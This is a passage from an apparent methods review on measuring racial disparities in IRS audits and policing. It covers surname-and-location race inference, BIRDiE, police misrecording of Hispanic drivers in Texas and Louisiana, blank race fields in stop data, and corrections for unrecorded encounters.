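Elzayn and colleagues applied this to about 148 million tax returns for 2014, of which the IRS had audited some 780,000. They inferred race from first name, surname and block group. Weighting gave an audit rate of 1.24% for Black taxpayers and 0.43% for everyone else, a gap of 0.81 percentage points. The slope gave a gap of 1.34 points. These estimates imply that Black taxpayers were 2.9 to 4.7 times as likely as others to be audited. Elzayn and colleagues report that the bounds proposed by Kallus and colleagues could not show even the direction of the gap in these data.

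They tested the two conditions by matching about 2.5 million taxpayers to North Carolina voter records with self-reported race, and found that both held there. Voter records from six other states gave similar results, and so did a version that inferred race from location alone.

The method worked less well for taxpayers who had not claimed the Earned Income Tax Credit, a benefit for low- and middle-income workers. The researchers could not confirm one of the method's conditions for this group, and the group's true gap in the North Carolina sample was slightly above the upper estimate. The true gap for part of a population can therefore fall outside the two estimates even when the gap for the whole population falls between them.

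Much of the overall disparity arose among people who claimed the credit. The main audit programme for them targeted wrongly claimed credits. In simulations, a programme that targeted the largest total of unpaid tax would have audited Black claimants less often than other claimants. The disparity depended heavily on which offence the agency chose to pursue, as it did with Seattle's focus on crack.

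With police stops, the true gap could easily fall outside the range between the two estimates. Officers may pay particular attention to Black people in mostly white areas, where they stand out. Suppose that police stop 15% of Westside's Black residents, 8% of Eastside's Black residents and 5% of white residents everywhere. The true gap is then 3.7 percentage points, but weighting gives 1.4 and the slope gives 2.1. Police departments using this method need a sample with known race, like the one the tax researchers had, to check that its conditions hold.

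### Using surnames to separate race from place

McCartan and colleagues use surnames to get a single estimate without assuming that race has no effect within a place. Their starting point is that the stop rate for people with surname $s$ in place $g$ is an average of the rates for each race $r$:

$$P(\text{stop} \mid s, g) = \sum_r P(\text{stop} \mid r, g)\; P(r \mid s, g)$$

The auditor can calculate the left side from records and get the last factor from BISG, so only the stop rate for each race in that place is unknown. Suppose a neighbourhood has two common surnames. People with one of them are 80% likely to be Black, and police stop 9% of them. People with the other are 20% likely to be Black, and police stop 6%. If $b$ and $w$ are the Black and white stop rates, then 0.8$b$ + 0.2$w$ = 9% and 0.2$b$ + 0.8$w$ = 6%. Solving these gives $b$ = 10% and $w$ = 5%, a gap of 5 points. If equal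 numbers of people had each surname, weighting people by these probabilities would give a gap of only 1.8 points.

Real data have thousands of surnames and random variation, so no set of rates fits every equation exactly. The researchers' model, Bayesian Instrumental Regression for Disparity Estimation (BIRDiE), estimates the rates that fit best. It keeps them between 0% and 100%, and one version also pools information across places to avoid extreme estimates for small places.

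BIRDiE assumes that surname is unrelated to the outcome among people of the same race in the same place, after accounting for any other recorded variables. This implies that police are as likely to stop a white man called Smith as his white neighbour called Thomas. The assumption is plausible for pedestrian stops, because officers rarely know a person's name beforehand. It is less plausible if officers look up a car's registered owner before pulling it over, or if a watch list adds points for having relatives with criminal records, since relatives often share a surname.

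Broad categories such as "Asian" are a problem here, as they are for BISG, because if police treat Indian and Vietnamese Americans differently, surnames will predict stops within the category. McCartan and colleagues suggest grouping surnames by national origin and checking whether the results change.

The researchers tested BIRDiE on a million North Carolina voters who had stated their race and tried to estimate how much more likely Black voters were than white voters to register as Democrats.

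| Method | Estimated gap |
|---|---|
| True gap, from self-reported race | 54.6 points |
| Probability weighting | 24.1 points |
| Threshold classification | 32.5 points |
| BIRDiE, two versions | 47.9 and 48.5 points |

The better version of BIRDiE had about 80% less error than weighting. Using census blocks instead of counties raised the share of voters whose race BISG got right from 76.2% to 79.6%, but only slightly improved the estimates of party registration. The method for combining race with the outcome mattered far more than the accuracy of the race estimates.

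Party registration is an especially hard test for weighting, since Black and white neighbours often belong to different parties. The improvement may be smaller for an outcome that depends more on place. BIRDiE also needs a list of the names and addresses of people who were not stopped, which police rarely have. Without one, the auditor cannot calculate a stop rate for each surname. The IRS has a comparable list because most people file a tax return. A police auditor might use voter or driving licence records, but these leave out some of the people whom police stop.

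### Using the outcome to improve the race estimates

Another approach is to correct the race probabilities themselves. In case one, Black people make up 90% of Eastside's residents but 95% of the people stopped there, and 10% of Westside's residents but 18% of the people stopped there. An auditor who used the percentages for people stopped would estimate 100 Black stops instead of 91 and find the true gap of 5 points. BIRDiE produces such revised probabilities as a by-product.

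Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues add records with known race to census counts and estimate race probabilities separately for each outcome, so people whom police stopped have different probabilities from people they did not stop. Like BIRDiE, this method assumes that surnames are unrelated to the outcome among people of the same race. A second version trains a machine-learning model on the outcome, an existing race estimate such as BISG's, and other relevant variables, so it does not depend on that assumption in the same way.

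A small sample of records with known race can make both versions inaccurate. In Westside, a random sample of 20 of the 55 stops would include three or four Black people on average, but could easily include one or seven. The estimated share of Black people among those stopped could therefore range from 5% to 35%.

An auditor without such records can still calculate how large the errors would have to be to change the conclusion. *De-Biasing the Bias* (Wastvedt, Snoke and colleagues, 2024) presents a method for doing this when checking medical algorithms. The method covers measures with the same form as a hit rate, so it could also be used with the outcome test.

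Suppose police carry out 1,000 searches and find contraband in 200. BISG puts the average probability of being Black at 50% among both the successful and the unsuccessful searches. The weighted hit rate is then 20% for Black and white people alike, which suggests that police treat them equally. But if Black people were actually the subjects of 40% of the successful searches and 52.5% of the unsuccessful ones, police found contraband on 80 of the 500 Black people they searched, or 16%, and on 120 of the 500 white people, or 24%. Errors of 10 and 2.5 percentage points in the average race probabilities would have hidden a gap of 8 points.

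Wastvedt and colleagues show that, once the auditor knows each group's share of all searches, the error in a group's hit rate depends only on those two averages. The auditor can choose a plausible range for each average, calculate the hit rates at the extremes and report the range of possible gaps. Choosing plausible ranges is hard, and BISG's accuracy among voters is a poor guide to its accuracy among people whom police search.

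## Using the race that officers write down

Many arrest reports, tickets and stop records have a race field, so an auditor may not need to infer race. But the entry is usually an officer's judgement, and for some groups it is often wrong.

### From the arrest report to the prison file

For *Race and Ethnicity (Mis)measurement in the U.S. Criminal Justice System*, Finlay, Luh and Mueller-Smith (2024) interviewed seven people who had worked with criminal justice records and read five sets of official guidelines to learn how a suspect's race is recorded and passed between agencies. The arresting officer enters the suspect's race on the police incident report shortly after the arrest. The report then goes to the jail, the prosecutor and the court, which treat it as the official account.

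Staff who handle the case later rarely correct the race that the officer wrote down. Using race in a court case could be illegal, so court staff see the field as irrelevant to their work and nobody checks it. Changing an entry requires formal paperwork. Prosecutors also have a reason to leave a mistake alone, because a defence lawyer could use the contradiction to argue that police had arrested the wrong person.

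Prisons record race more carefully. Staff interview new prisoners and want to know their race because gangs often form along racial lines and rivals have to be housed apart. Prisons also keep their own databases, which are easier to update. The research interviews behind this account covered only a handful of states, but the data fit what the interviewees described.

### How often the labels match census answers

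Finlay and colleagues linked court records from 10 states and prison records from 14 to the same people's entries in the 2000 and 2010 censuses and in Social Security files. Those entries mostly come from the people themselves or their families. The researchers left out census forms from prisons and jails, where staff may have supplied the race. They compared each person's census race with the race recorded in the justice records for 2000 to 2019.

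The labels disagreed for 17% of defendants and 10% of prisoners, and the errors fell mainly on a few groups:

| Race in census and Social Security records | Defendants with the same race in court records | Prisoners with the same race in prison records |
|---|---|---|
| White | 95% | 97% |
| Black | 97% | 98% |
| Hispanic | 16% | 67% |
| American Indian or Alaska Native | 38% | 50% |
| Asian or Pacific Islander | 28% | 24% |

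Courts recorded about 69% of Hispanic defendants as white and 10% as Black. But 94% of the defendants whom courts labelled Hispanic were also Hispanic in the census data. An auditor can therefore mostly trust a Hispanic label, but can't assume that a defendant labelled white is not Hispanic.

Bad matching between the databases could produce the same result, so the researchers ran two checks. The recorded sex agreed for more than 98% of people. Self-reported race in Medicaid files agreed with the census data 91% to 92% of the time, even for people who also had court or prison records. The matching therefore seems sound, though it misses people without a Social Security or taxpayer number, including many undocumented immigrants.

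These errors also distort comparisons between Black and white people. The court records labelled 57.4% of defendants white and 36.4% Black, but the shares in the census data were 48.2% and 34.9%. If an auditor divides the court figures by census counts of non-Hispanic residents, the white rate comes out 19% too high and the Black rate 4% too high, so the Black-to-white ratio is 12% too low. An auditor who studies only Black and white defendants therefore still has to account for Hispanic defendants.

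The researchers also used the linked data to recalculate national imprisonment rates. For 2018, their rates were 20% higher for white people and 17% higher for Black people than those the Bureau of Justice Statistics had published, which amounts to about 86,000 more white prisoners and 80,000 more Black prisoners. Their rate for American Indians and Alaska Natives was about 45% higher on average from 2010 onward.

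Officers' errors are not the main reason for the white and Black revisions, because the Bureau already adjusts prison records to match surveys in which prisoners state their own race. In the 2016 survey, 11.3% of state prisoners chose two or more races, and the Bureau publishes no count for them. In the census data, only 0.4% of prisoners were in the equivalent category. Finlay and colleagues argue that the survey's figure must be wrong because it implies that multiracial adults go to prison at more than three times the rate of Black adults, although multiracial adults' education and earnings are more like those of white and Hispanic adults. Their argument is persuasive, but the census answers date from 2000 and 2010, and multiracial identification has grown since. The true rates may lie between the two sets of estimates.

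### Texas troopers and Hispanic drivers

Officers can record the wrong race by mistake. Skin tone, clothing, names and occupation all affect how people judge someone's race, and a computer may fill in the field before the officer looks at it. But officers also know that others may count their stops and searches by race, which gives some of them a reason to record the wrong race on purpose. The best evidence on deliberate mislabeling comes from Texas.

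Texas law requires officers to record the race of every driver they warn, ticket or arrest, and lists Hispanic separately from white. The Texas Tribune (2015) reported that the Hispanic share of state troopers' tickets doubled from 10.5% in 2009 to 21.8% in 2014. The white share fell from 71.1% to 58.8%, while the Hispanic share of the state's population rose only from 36.9% to 38.6%. The criminologist Greg Ridgeway, who had studied New York's pedestrian stops, told the newspaper that the rise might reflect either better recording or a change in policing.

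Two months later, KXAN's *Texas troopers ticketing Hispanic drivers as white* (2015) showed how poor the recording was. The Austin television station's investigation covered more than 16 million records from 2010 onwards. The most common surname among drivers whom troopers had recorded as white was Smith, followed by Garcia, Martinez, Hernandez, Gonzalez and Rodriguez.

Over five years, troopers recorded about 1.6 million drivers as Hispanic and more than 1.9 million drivers with typically Hispanic names as white. The station's reporter, Brian Collister, later gave the second figure as about 1.6 million in *Finding Errors in Texas Data*. If all the drivers with typically Hispanic names who were recorded as white were Hispanic, the Hispanic share of the records would rise from about 10% to at least 20%.

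Collister also checked about 150 of the original tickets and about 50 dashboard videos to rule out typing errors. In one video, a driver speaks Spanish to a Hispanic trooper, who also speaks it, and says he is from Mexico. The trooper recorded the driver as white.

The Texas Department of Public Safety, which runs the troopers, blamed its data systems. The patrol car's computer filled in the race field automatically, and Texas driving licences had offered Hispanic as an option only since 2013. Many drivers renew online and visit a licence office only once in 12 years, so old entries persist. The department also noted that surnames are an unreliable guide to ethnicity, since a white woman may take a Hispanic husband's name.

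This plausibly explains many of the errors but does not excuse them, because the department's director, Steven McCraw, acknowledged that troopers knew about the computer's limits and had been trained to choose the race themselves. At a hearing that month, which The Texas Tribune covered, the committee's chairman noted that the errors understated the number of Hispanic drivers stopped.

McCraw told troopers to ask drivers their race. A month later he withdrew the order and told them to record what they believed the driver's race to be, then let the driver confirm or dispute it when signing the ticket. According to KXAN (2017), up to 18% of the drivers whom troopers recorded as white on tickets before the investigation had Hispanic surnames, compared with 4% in 2016.

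In its reply, the department also said that the databases American police forces share have five race codes, and Hispanic isn't one of them. Ethnicity goes in a separate, supplementary field. FBI arrest figures likewise keep ethnicity apart from race, so a table by race alone counts most Hispanic arrestees as white. Using such a table as a benchmark overstates white people's share of arrests, as with the court records above.

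### A test for deliberate misrecording

In *Not so black and white*, Elizabeth Luh (2022) looked for intent in the Texas records. She started from the outcome test, in which a low hit rate for Hispanic drivers suggests that troopers search them on weaker evidence. Texas published search results by race, so a trooper could make their figures look better by recording a failed search of a Hispanic driver as a search of a white one.

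Relabelling a successful search would be riskier, because the case may go to court, where a judge or lawyer could notice the error. Unbiased troopers would gain nothing from relabelling either kind. Honest mistakes should therefore be equally common after both, and deliberate ones should be concentrated after failures. Luh's measure of bias is the difference:

$$v = P(\text{mislabelled} \mid \text{search failed}) - P(\text{mislabelled} \mid \text{search succeeded})$$

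An invented example shows what selective relabelling does to the outcome test. Suppose troopers search 100 Hispanic and 100 white drivers and find contraband on 25 Hispanic drivers and 40 white drivers. They then record 20 of the Hispanic drivers as white.

| Labels in the records | Hispanic searches and finds | Hispanic hit rate | White searches and finds | White hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
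| All correct | 100, 25 | 25% | 100, 40 | 40% |
| 20 Hispanic drivers relabelled at random | 80, 20 | 25% | 120, 45 | 37.5% |
| 20 Hispanic drivers relabelled, all after failed searches | 80, 25 | 31% | 120, 40 | 33% |

Random errors do not change the Hispanic hit rate but slightly lower the white one, so the gap shrinks from 15 points to 12.5. Relabelling only the failed searches shrinks it to 2 points.

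Luh had drivers' names and addresses for nearly 220,000 searches between 2010 and November 2015. She counted a driver as Hispanic if the trooper had recorded them as Hispanic, or if at least 90% of people with their surname were Hispanic and their home ZIP code was at least 75% Hispanic. She also counted people with Hispanic surnames and addresses in Spanish-speaking countries. This gave 48,780 searches of drivers she counted as Hispanic. Troopers had recorded a different race in about 26% of them, and the rate was 2.3 percentage points higher after failed searches than after successful ones. This difference is statistically significant but small, so most of the mislabelling did not depend on what the search found.

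The test provides little evidence about Black drivers. Luh could identify a mislabelled Black driver only by an address in a ZIP code that was more than 90% Black, and Texas has few such ZIP codes. About 80 drivers qualified, out of roughly 38,000 searches.

Searches found contraband on 27.7% of drivers recorded as Hispanic and 38.1% of those recorded as white. Correcting the labels changed these rates to 24.7% and 40.2% and widened the gap from 10.4 points to 15.5, so mislabelling had hidden about a third of it. The 2.3-point difference explains only a small part of this widening, since on its own it would have raised the Hispanic hit rate from 24.7% to about 25.3%. Luh's estimate compares searches in the same county and at similar times, so the rest probably comes from troopers mislabelling more drivers in places or circumstances where searches seldom found anything.

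There is also an innocent explanation for the 2.3 points. A search that finds drugs usually leads to an arrest, so the trooper spends more time with the driver and does more paperwork. The trooper is then more likely to notice that the computer has filled in "white" and to correct it. Luh's model treats the lower error rate after successful searches as a sign that troopers feared being caught, but closer attention would produce the same pattern.

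Luh also scored individual troopers. The quarter with the highest scores recorded almost the same hit rate for Hispanic drivers as for white drivers, while troopers with scores near zero recorded a rate about 6 points lower for Hispanic drivers. After the rule change, the top quarter's recorded Hispanic hit rate fell by about 10 points relative to troopers with scores near zero. With corrected race labels for the earlier years, the fall was 3.5 points and not statistically significant, which suggests that the top quarter changed what they wrote more than whom they searched. Troopers with higher scores also drew more complaints.

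The results for individual troopers are less reliable than the overall figure of 2.3 points. Few troopers searched enough Hispanic drivers for a precise score, and any trooper who misrecords race after failed searches, even by chance, will have both a high score and an inflated hit rate. The overall figure makes it likely that some Texas troopers deliberately misrecorded race, but it doesn't show how many did.

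### Tickets in Louisiana

Luh's test detects selective mislabelling, so it would miss a force that mislabels almost everyone. This seems to have happened in Jefferson Parish, outside New Orleans, where about 18% of residents are Hispanic. ProPublica and two public radio stations examined nearly six years of traffic tickets there. Sheriff's deputies had marked six drivers as Hispanic on more than 73,000 tickets, and state police had marked none on almost 80,000.

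Five of the ten most common surnames among drivers the sheriff's office recorded as white were Rodriguez, Martinez, Hernandez, Garcia and Lopez. More than 90% of Americans with each of those names are Hispanic.

The state police said they followed the national race codes, which do not include Hispanic. But New Orleans police, who use the same national databases, marked about 7,000 drivers as Hispanic in the same period. Sheriff's deputies wrote the race on each ticket by hand, as a single letter, so the office could not blame a computer in the car. Its policy banned deliberate misrecording, and the office did not answer the reporters' questions.

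Alex del Carmen, a specialist in racial profiling, told the reporters that intent is hard to prove, and that a deputy might be lazy or might want to lower the count of Hispanic drivers stopped. Either way, the effect on an audit is the same. According to the tickets, deputies cite white drivers roughly in line with their share of the population, but only because the "white" total includes what appear to be thousands of Hispanic drivers. Nobody can calculate a rate for Hispanic drivers. The reporters tried to reassign race by surname but gave up because too many names were ambiguous and the tickets had little address information.

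### The same driver under two labels

Inconsistent labels can also be useful. *Testing for racial bias using inconsistent perceptions of race* compares how police treated the same driver at different stops, depending on which race the officer wrote down. In Arizona, Colorado and Texas, about 805,000 drivers had been stopped more than once, and 9% of them had different races on record. Three-quarters of those were white at one stop and Hispanic at another, which left 54,170 drivers and 157,755 stops to analyse. The model is:

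$$y_{it} = \alpha_i + \beta X_{it} + \delta r_{it} + \epsilon_{it}$$

Here $y_{it}$ is 1 if police searched driver $i$ at stop $t$, and $r_{it}$ is 1 if the officer recorded the driver as Hispanic and 0 if white. The variable $X_{it}$ describes circumstances such as place and time, and $\epsilon_{it}$ is what remains unexplained. Each driver's baseline, $\alpha_i$, captures everything about them that stays the same between stops, such as an old criminal record. The result of interest, $\delta$, is the change in the chance of a search when the recorded race changes from white to Hispanic.

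The search rate was an estimated 0.4 percentage points higher when officers recorded these drivers as Hispanic (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 0.5). Police searched the drivers at 1.7% of stops on average, so this is an increase of about a quarter. The result held when the researchers controlled for the county, the time and the individual officer. In Arizona and Colorado, the arrest rate was higher by a similar amount.

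This design avoids the usual objection that Hispanic and white drivers differ in ways the records don't show. Its weakness is that officers may search a driver, spend longer with them, read their documents and only then write "Hispanic". Search rates would then be higher under the Hispanic label even if race played no part in the decision. The researchers could check this in Arizona, which records how long stops last, and the gap was still 0.6 points after they allowed for duration. They also consider that deciding to search may make an officer see the driver as Hispanic, which they regard as a form of bias too.

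Misrecording like that in Texas would lower the estimate, because officers would be hiding searches of Hispanic drivers by recording the drivers as white. The researchers left out periods when earlier work suggested this was happening. More importantly, the result covers only people whom some officers see as white and others as Hispanic. The effect may be larger or smaller for drivers whom every officer would see as Hispanic, and the study does not cover Black drivers.

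### Perceived race or self-reported race

Whether a mismatch between an officer's label and a census answer is an error depends on what the auditor wants to measure. Officers who discriminate act on the race they perceive, so a test of their decisions needs perceived race. Self-reported race would hide anti-Hispanic discrimination against someone who identifies as white but whom officers take for Hispanic. To measure how much policing a community bears, the auditor needs to know who belongs to that community, and people's own answers are a better guide to that than officers' labels.

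Suppose a town has 1,000 residents who call themselves Hispanic and 1,000 who call themselves white. Officers perceive 300 of the Hispanic residents as white. They stop 10% of the people they perceive as Hispanic and 5% of the people they perceive as white, and write down what they perceive.

| Race used for stops and for residents | Hispanic stop rate | White stop rate | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
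| Perceived for both | 70 of 700, or 10% | 65 of 1,300, or 5% | 2.0 |
| Self-reported for both | 85 of 1,000, or 8.5% | 50 of 1,000, or 5% | 1.7 |
| Perceived for stops, self-reported for residents | 70 of 1,000, or 7% | 65 of 1,000, or 6.5% | 1.1 |

The ratio of 2.0 correctly describes how officers treat people, and 1.7 correctly describes the difference in burden between the two communities. The ratio of 1.1 has no valid interpretation, but it is the easiest to calculate because police records supply the stops and the census supplies the residents. An auditor who divides those stops by those residents can make a large disparity almost disappear, even if no one has falsified a record.

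Nobody knows how many residents officers would perceive as Hispanic, so an auditor can't calculate the 2.0 from real data. Perceived race is most useful when the same records cover everyone who was at risk of the outcome. For example, an auditor can compare search rates among stopped drivers, or hit rates among searched drivers, without census figures. These comparisons work only if the field contains the officer's perception. Under the Texas rule that followed the investigation, drivers could dispute the entry, so some entries may be self-reported.

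Calculating the ratio of 1.7 requires the self-reported race of the people stopped. BISG estimates self-reported race, because its surname and location tables come from census answers. Even perfect estimates would therefore understate the discrimination in this town, because the Hispanic group would include the 300 people whom officers treat as white.

An audit that matches forecast boxes to census data is consistent because it uses self-reported race throughout. Person-based forecasts are harder to audit, because any race field probably comes from arrest records. The count that put Latinos at 25% of Chicago's list may be too low for this reason, and comparing it with the city's census population would mix officer-recorded and self-reported race. The error may be smaller in Chicago than elsewhere, since Finlay and colleagues found that Illinois prisons were among the best at recording Hispanic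 prisoners, although they had no court data from the state.

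## Handling blank race fields and encounters that left no record

An auditor can check whether an officer recorded the wrong race, but many records have no race entry. In traffic-stop data that Stanford University researchers collected, race is blank for 47% of stops by Georgia's state patrol, 31% of stops in Chicago and 99.9% of stops in Seattle. Other people appear in no record because officers saw them but did not stop them.

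### Three kinds of missing data

*Measuring the Impact of Missingness in Traffic Stop Data* (Kher and Hardin, 2026) uses the standard division of missing data into three kinds. An auditor's options for handling blank race fields depend on which kind they are. Suppose police stop 500 Black drivers and 500 white drivers, and search 50 of the Black drivers and 25 of the white drivers. The true search rates are 10% and 5%, a gap of 5 percentage points.

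Data are missing completely at random if every record has the same chance of a blank, as when a computer fault wipes the race from a random fifth of the records. The auditor can then drop the incomplete records, which only makes the sample smaller. About 400 drivers remain in each group, with about 40 and 20 searches, so the gap in search rates is still about 5 points.

Data are missing at random if the chance of a blank depends only on facts that the records do contain. Suppose half of each group's stops happen at night, when police search 16% of Black drivers and 8% of white drivers, compared with 4% and 2% by day. The overall gap in search rates is 5 percentage points. If officers skip the race field on 40% of night stops, regardless of the driver's race, and never on day stops, dropping the blanks shrinks the gap to 4.25 points. The auditor can restore the 5-point gap by imputation, which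 fills in blanks using similar complete records (here, night stops with the same search result), or by counting each complete night record as 1.67 records.

Data are missing not at random if the chance of a blank depends on the missing value itself, or on something nobody recorded. Suppose officers leave race blank on 20 of their 50 searches of Black drivers and complete every other record. Dropping the blanks gives search rates of 6.25% for Black drivers and 5% for white drivers, a gap of 1.25 points. Imputation raises the gap only to 1.6 points, because the complete searches cover 30 Black and 25 white drivers, so the auditor would assign only about 11 of the 20 blanks to Black drivers. From these records, the auditor can only say that the gap lies between −2.4 points, if all 20 drivers were white, and 5 points, if all 20 were Black.

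An auditor can't tell from the data alone whether race values are missing at random, because that depends on the missing values themselves. Imputation therefore always involves an assumption. For example, *A Causal Framework to Evaluate Racial Bias in Law Enforcement Systems* lacks race data for 911 calls that did not lead to a stop. It assumes that calls of a given type have the same racial mix as the stops that such calls usually lead to, and acknowledges that this is imperfect. If officers answering the same type of call are more likely to stop Black people, the stops will overstate the Black share of the calls.

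Officers may leave race fields blank deliberately. Kher and Hardin quote two researchers who reviewed traffic-stop studies and observed that, for officers who think race does not affect their decisions, "data collection only redounds to their detriment". Only 19 of the 100 studies in that review addressed missing data or recording rates.

### Blanks in the Stanford data

The Stanford collection has 88 datasets from state patrols and city police, covering more than 100 million stops. Eleven of the datasets have no race field. Pierson and colleagues, who built the collection, received data from 31 states but excluded 11 from their analysis, in some cases because officers had not regularly recorded race. Their results therefore describe states that keep better records.

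Kher and Hardin tested whether values were missing completely at random. They calculated the weekly share of blanks in each of up to 20 common fields per dataset, such as race, age and search. They then averaged these shares across fields for each week and measured how strongly the average was related to the date, using a statistic that detects nonlinear as well as linear relationships.

If entries were blank completely at random, the weekly share of blanks would stay roughly constant. In most datasets it jumped, drifted or became more erratic. Kher and Hardin looked more closely at eight datasets in which at least 10% of the entries for race, search or contraband were blank. The share of blanks rose over time in three of them and fell in two. It peaked in the early morning in Chicago, New Jersey, Ohio and Wisconsin, and in Chicago it was higher in the city centre.

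These patterns are good evidence that the data are not missing completely at random. They are weaker evidence that race is missing not at random, because the records include date, hour and place, and an auditor could adjust for them. The weekly figures also average many fields, so they are weak evidence about race in particular. Kher and Hardin acknowledge that their method cannot detect data missing not at random. They reject imputation anyway, mainly because officers record the data that others use to judge them. This seems a sensible precaution, but it rests on a judgement about officers' motives rather than a finding.

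Seattle is the extreme case, with race recorded for only about 330 of almost 320,000 stops, so no method can recover a racial gap from its data. Kher and Hardin note that the problem may have arisen when the data was transferred, and that newer versions may have fixed it. Race records can also be unreliable when almost none are blank, as with those of the Texas troopers.

### Every possible answer for Belmont County

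When data may be missing not at random, Kher and Hardin calculate the outcome test's hit rates under every possible way of filling in the blanks. They illustrate the method with the Ohio state patrol's searches in Belmont County.

| Recorded race | Searches | Searches that found contraband | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 215 | 45 | 20.9% |
| White | 2,012 | 286 | 14.2% |
| Blank | 647 | 4 | 0.6% |

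An auditor who drops the blanks finds that the Black hit rate is 0.067 (6.7 percentage points) higher than the white one. By the logic of the outcome test, this suggests that troopers search white drivers on weaker evidence. But the blank searches outnumber the searches of Black drivers by three to one. Let $a$ be the number of the 4 successful blank searches that involved Black drivers, and $b$ the number of the 643 unsuccessful ones. If everyone else was white, the gap is

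$$\frac{45 + a}{215 + a + b} - \frac{286 + (4 - a)}{2012 + (4 - a) + (643 - b)}$$

The gap is largest, at +0.116, if all 4 successful searches were of Black drivers and all 643 failures were of white drivers, and smallest, at −0.091, if the reverse is true. The records are therefore compatible with a large disparity against either group.

Of the 87 Ohio counties with blank race fields, 77 had a higher hit rate for Black drivers when Kher and Hardin dropped the blanks. In 66 of those, some way of filling them in would reverse the result. In 5 of the other 10 counties, the result could reverse in the opposite direction. Ohio was unusual:

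| State | Stops with race blank | Counties or departments with blanks | Number where the gap could reverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ohio | 8.7% | 87 | 71 |
| Washington | 28.2% | 31 | 6 |
| Wisconsin | 14.5% | 49 | 5 |
| Colorado | 12.9% | 32 | 2 |
| Maryland | 0.4% | 60 | 2 |

The overall share of blank race fields is a poor guide to how much they affect the results. Washington has three times Ohio's share, but its results are much more stable. The effect depends on how different the hit rate is for searches with no race recorded, and on how many of these there are relative to searches of Black drivers. For New Jersey, California and Chicago, Kher and Hardin could not calculate a range, because records with a blank race field also have blank search fields.

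Kher and Hardin conclude that including the blanks reveals more discrimination against Black drivers in Ohio than dropping them does, because most ways of filling in the blanks move the gap in that direction. This inference is unsound because it treats every combination of $a$ and $b$ as equally likely. In Belmont County, 71% of the 3,220 combinations give a lower hit rate for Black drivers. But in all of those, Black drivers account for at least 27% of the unsuccessful blank searches, compared with only 9% of the unsuccessful searches with a recorded race. If their share of the blank searches were the same as their share of the others, the gap would be about +0.055, close to the original figure.

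The range is still correct, but an auditor can make it more useful by reporting the point at which the conclusion changes. Here, it would change if troopers left race blank for Black drivers three times as often as the recorded searches would suggest. That is possible if they were hiding failed searches, as some troopers in Texas probably did. The hit rate of 0.6% may also reflect some other difference, such as a contraband field that officers left at "no" by default.

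The method also counts every blank as either Black or white. Allowing for Hispanic and Asian drivers would not widen the range in Belmont County, because both extremes already assign all the blanks, but fewer blanks could then belong to Black drivers. The method produces no estimate for Hispanic drivers.

### People whom officers see but don't stop

Auditors can count records with a blank race field, but they can't count the times an officer noticed someone and moved on, because those encounters left no record. Knox, Lowe and Mummolo (2020) argue in *Administrative Records Mask Racially Biased Policing* that these missing encounters can hide bias even in how police treat the people they do stop.

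The unit of analysis is the encounter, which begins when an officer sees someone. In some encounters, such as a violent crime in progress, officers would stop the person regardless of race. In others, they would stop a Black or Hispanic person but let a white person pass. If officers discriminate in this way, the recorded stops of white people are mostly serious cases, while those of Black and Hispanic people include both serious and trivial ones. Officers use force less often in trivial cases, so the additional stops lower the average rate of force in recorded stops of Black and Hispanic people.

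Suppose officers see 1,000 Black and 1,000 white pedestrians in the same circumstances. In each group, 100 people are committing an assault and 50 are jaywalking. Officers stop everyone committing an assault but stop jaywalkers only if they are Black.

| | Black | White |
|---|---|---|
| People seen | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Stops for assault, and uses of force | 100, 24 | 100, 20 |
| Stops for jaywalking, and uses of force | 50, 3 | 0, 0 |
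| Force per recorded stop | 18% | 20% |
| Force per person seen | 2.7% | 2.0% |

Officers are harsher to Black people who commit assault, and they use force on three Black jaywalkers whom they would have ignored if the jaywalkers had been white. But an auditor who has only the stop records would conclude that officers treat white people slightly more harshly. Adding more details about each stop to the analysis would not fully solve the problem, because the white jaywalkers are not in the data.

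### Correcting for the missing encounters

To correct the figure, Knox and colleagues need $\rho$, the share of recorded stops of minority civilians that officers would not have made if the person had been white. If $f_m$ and $f_w$ are the rates of force in recorded stops of minority and white civilians, the extra force that a stopped minority civilian faces because of race is

$$f_m - (1 - \rho)\, f_w$$

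The formula includes the factor $1 - \rho$ because only that share of the minority stops would have happened if the person had been white. In the example, 50 of the 150 stops of Black people are discriminatory, so $\rho$ is one-third. The formula gives 18% − ⅔ × 20% = 4.7 percentage points. Over 150 stops, that is 7 extra uses of force, which matches the difference between 27 and 20.

For the effect of race across all stops, including those of white people, the records give only a lower and an upper limit, even if the auditor knows $\rho$. The limits depend on four assumptions:

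- Police record every encounter in which they use force.
- Officers never stop a white person in circumstances where they would let a minority civilian pass.
- Force is at least as likely in stops that officers would make whatever the person's race as in discriminatory stops.
- Once the auditor accounts for recorded circumstances such as precinct and time of day, officers come across white and minority civilians in comparable situations.

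The assumption about stopping white people might sometimes fail, for example when an officer stops a white person who looks out of place in a Black neighbourhood on suspicion of buying drugs. Knox and colleagues removed stops for suspected drug deals and got similar results. The assumption about force could fail if the officers who make the most discriminatory stops are also the quickest to use force. Some measures of bias based on recorded stops could then be too high instead of too low.

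Knox and colleagues applied the method to about five million pedestrian stops that New York police recorded between 2003 and 2013. The economist Roland Fryer had compared the use of force in these stops by race. His approach implies that about 10% of the 779,894 uses of force against Black and Hispanic people would not have happened if they had been white, while the corrected estimate is 39%. The correction also raises the estimated number of Black and Hispanic people whom officers handcuffed because of their race from 10,000 to about 56,000. Fryer's approach gives 3.9 extra handcuffings per 1,000 encounters with Black people, and the corrected estimate is at least 15.5.

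Most of that increase comes from the value of $\rho$. If substituting the white rate removes 10% of the force, the white rate is 90% of the minority rate. With $\rho$ at 0.32, the formula gives 1 − 0.68 × 0.9, or 39%. If the records had shown no gap, the result would still have been 32%. The result is therefore only as reliable as the estimate of $\rho$, which stop records cannot provide because almost any value is consistent with them.

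Knox and colleagues took the 32% from Gelman, Fagan and Kiss's comparison of New York's stops with the previous year's arrests. They consider it conservative because past discrimination probably inflated the number of arrests of Black people. Ridgeway's study, which reached the opposite conclusion about Black pedestrians, would imply a much lower value. But a separate study of how often New York's stops turned up evidence of a crime supports the higher one, implying that at least 34% of the stops of Black people were discriminatory. That comparison has the usual weaknesses of the outcome test.

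In a *Corrigendum* (2026), Knox, Lowe and Mummolo report that a coding error had set $\rho$ to 0.35 instead of 0.32 in their table of estimates for Black people. The corrected figures differ slightly and do not affect their conclusions.

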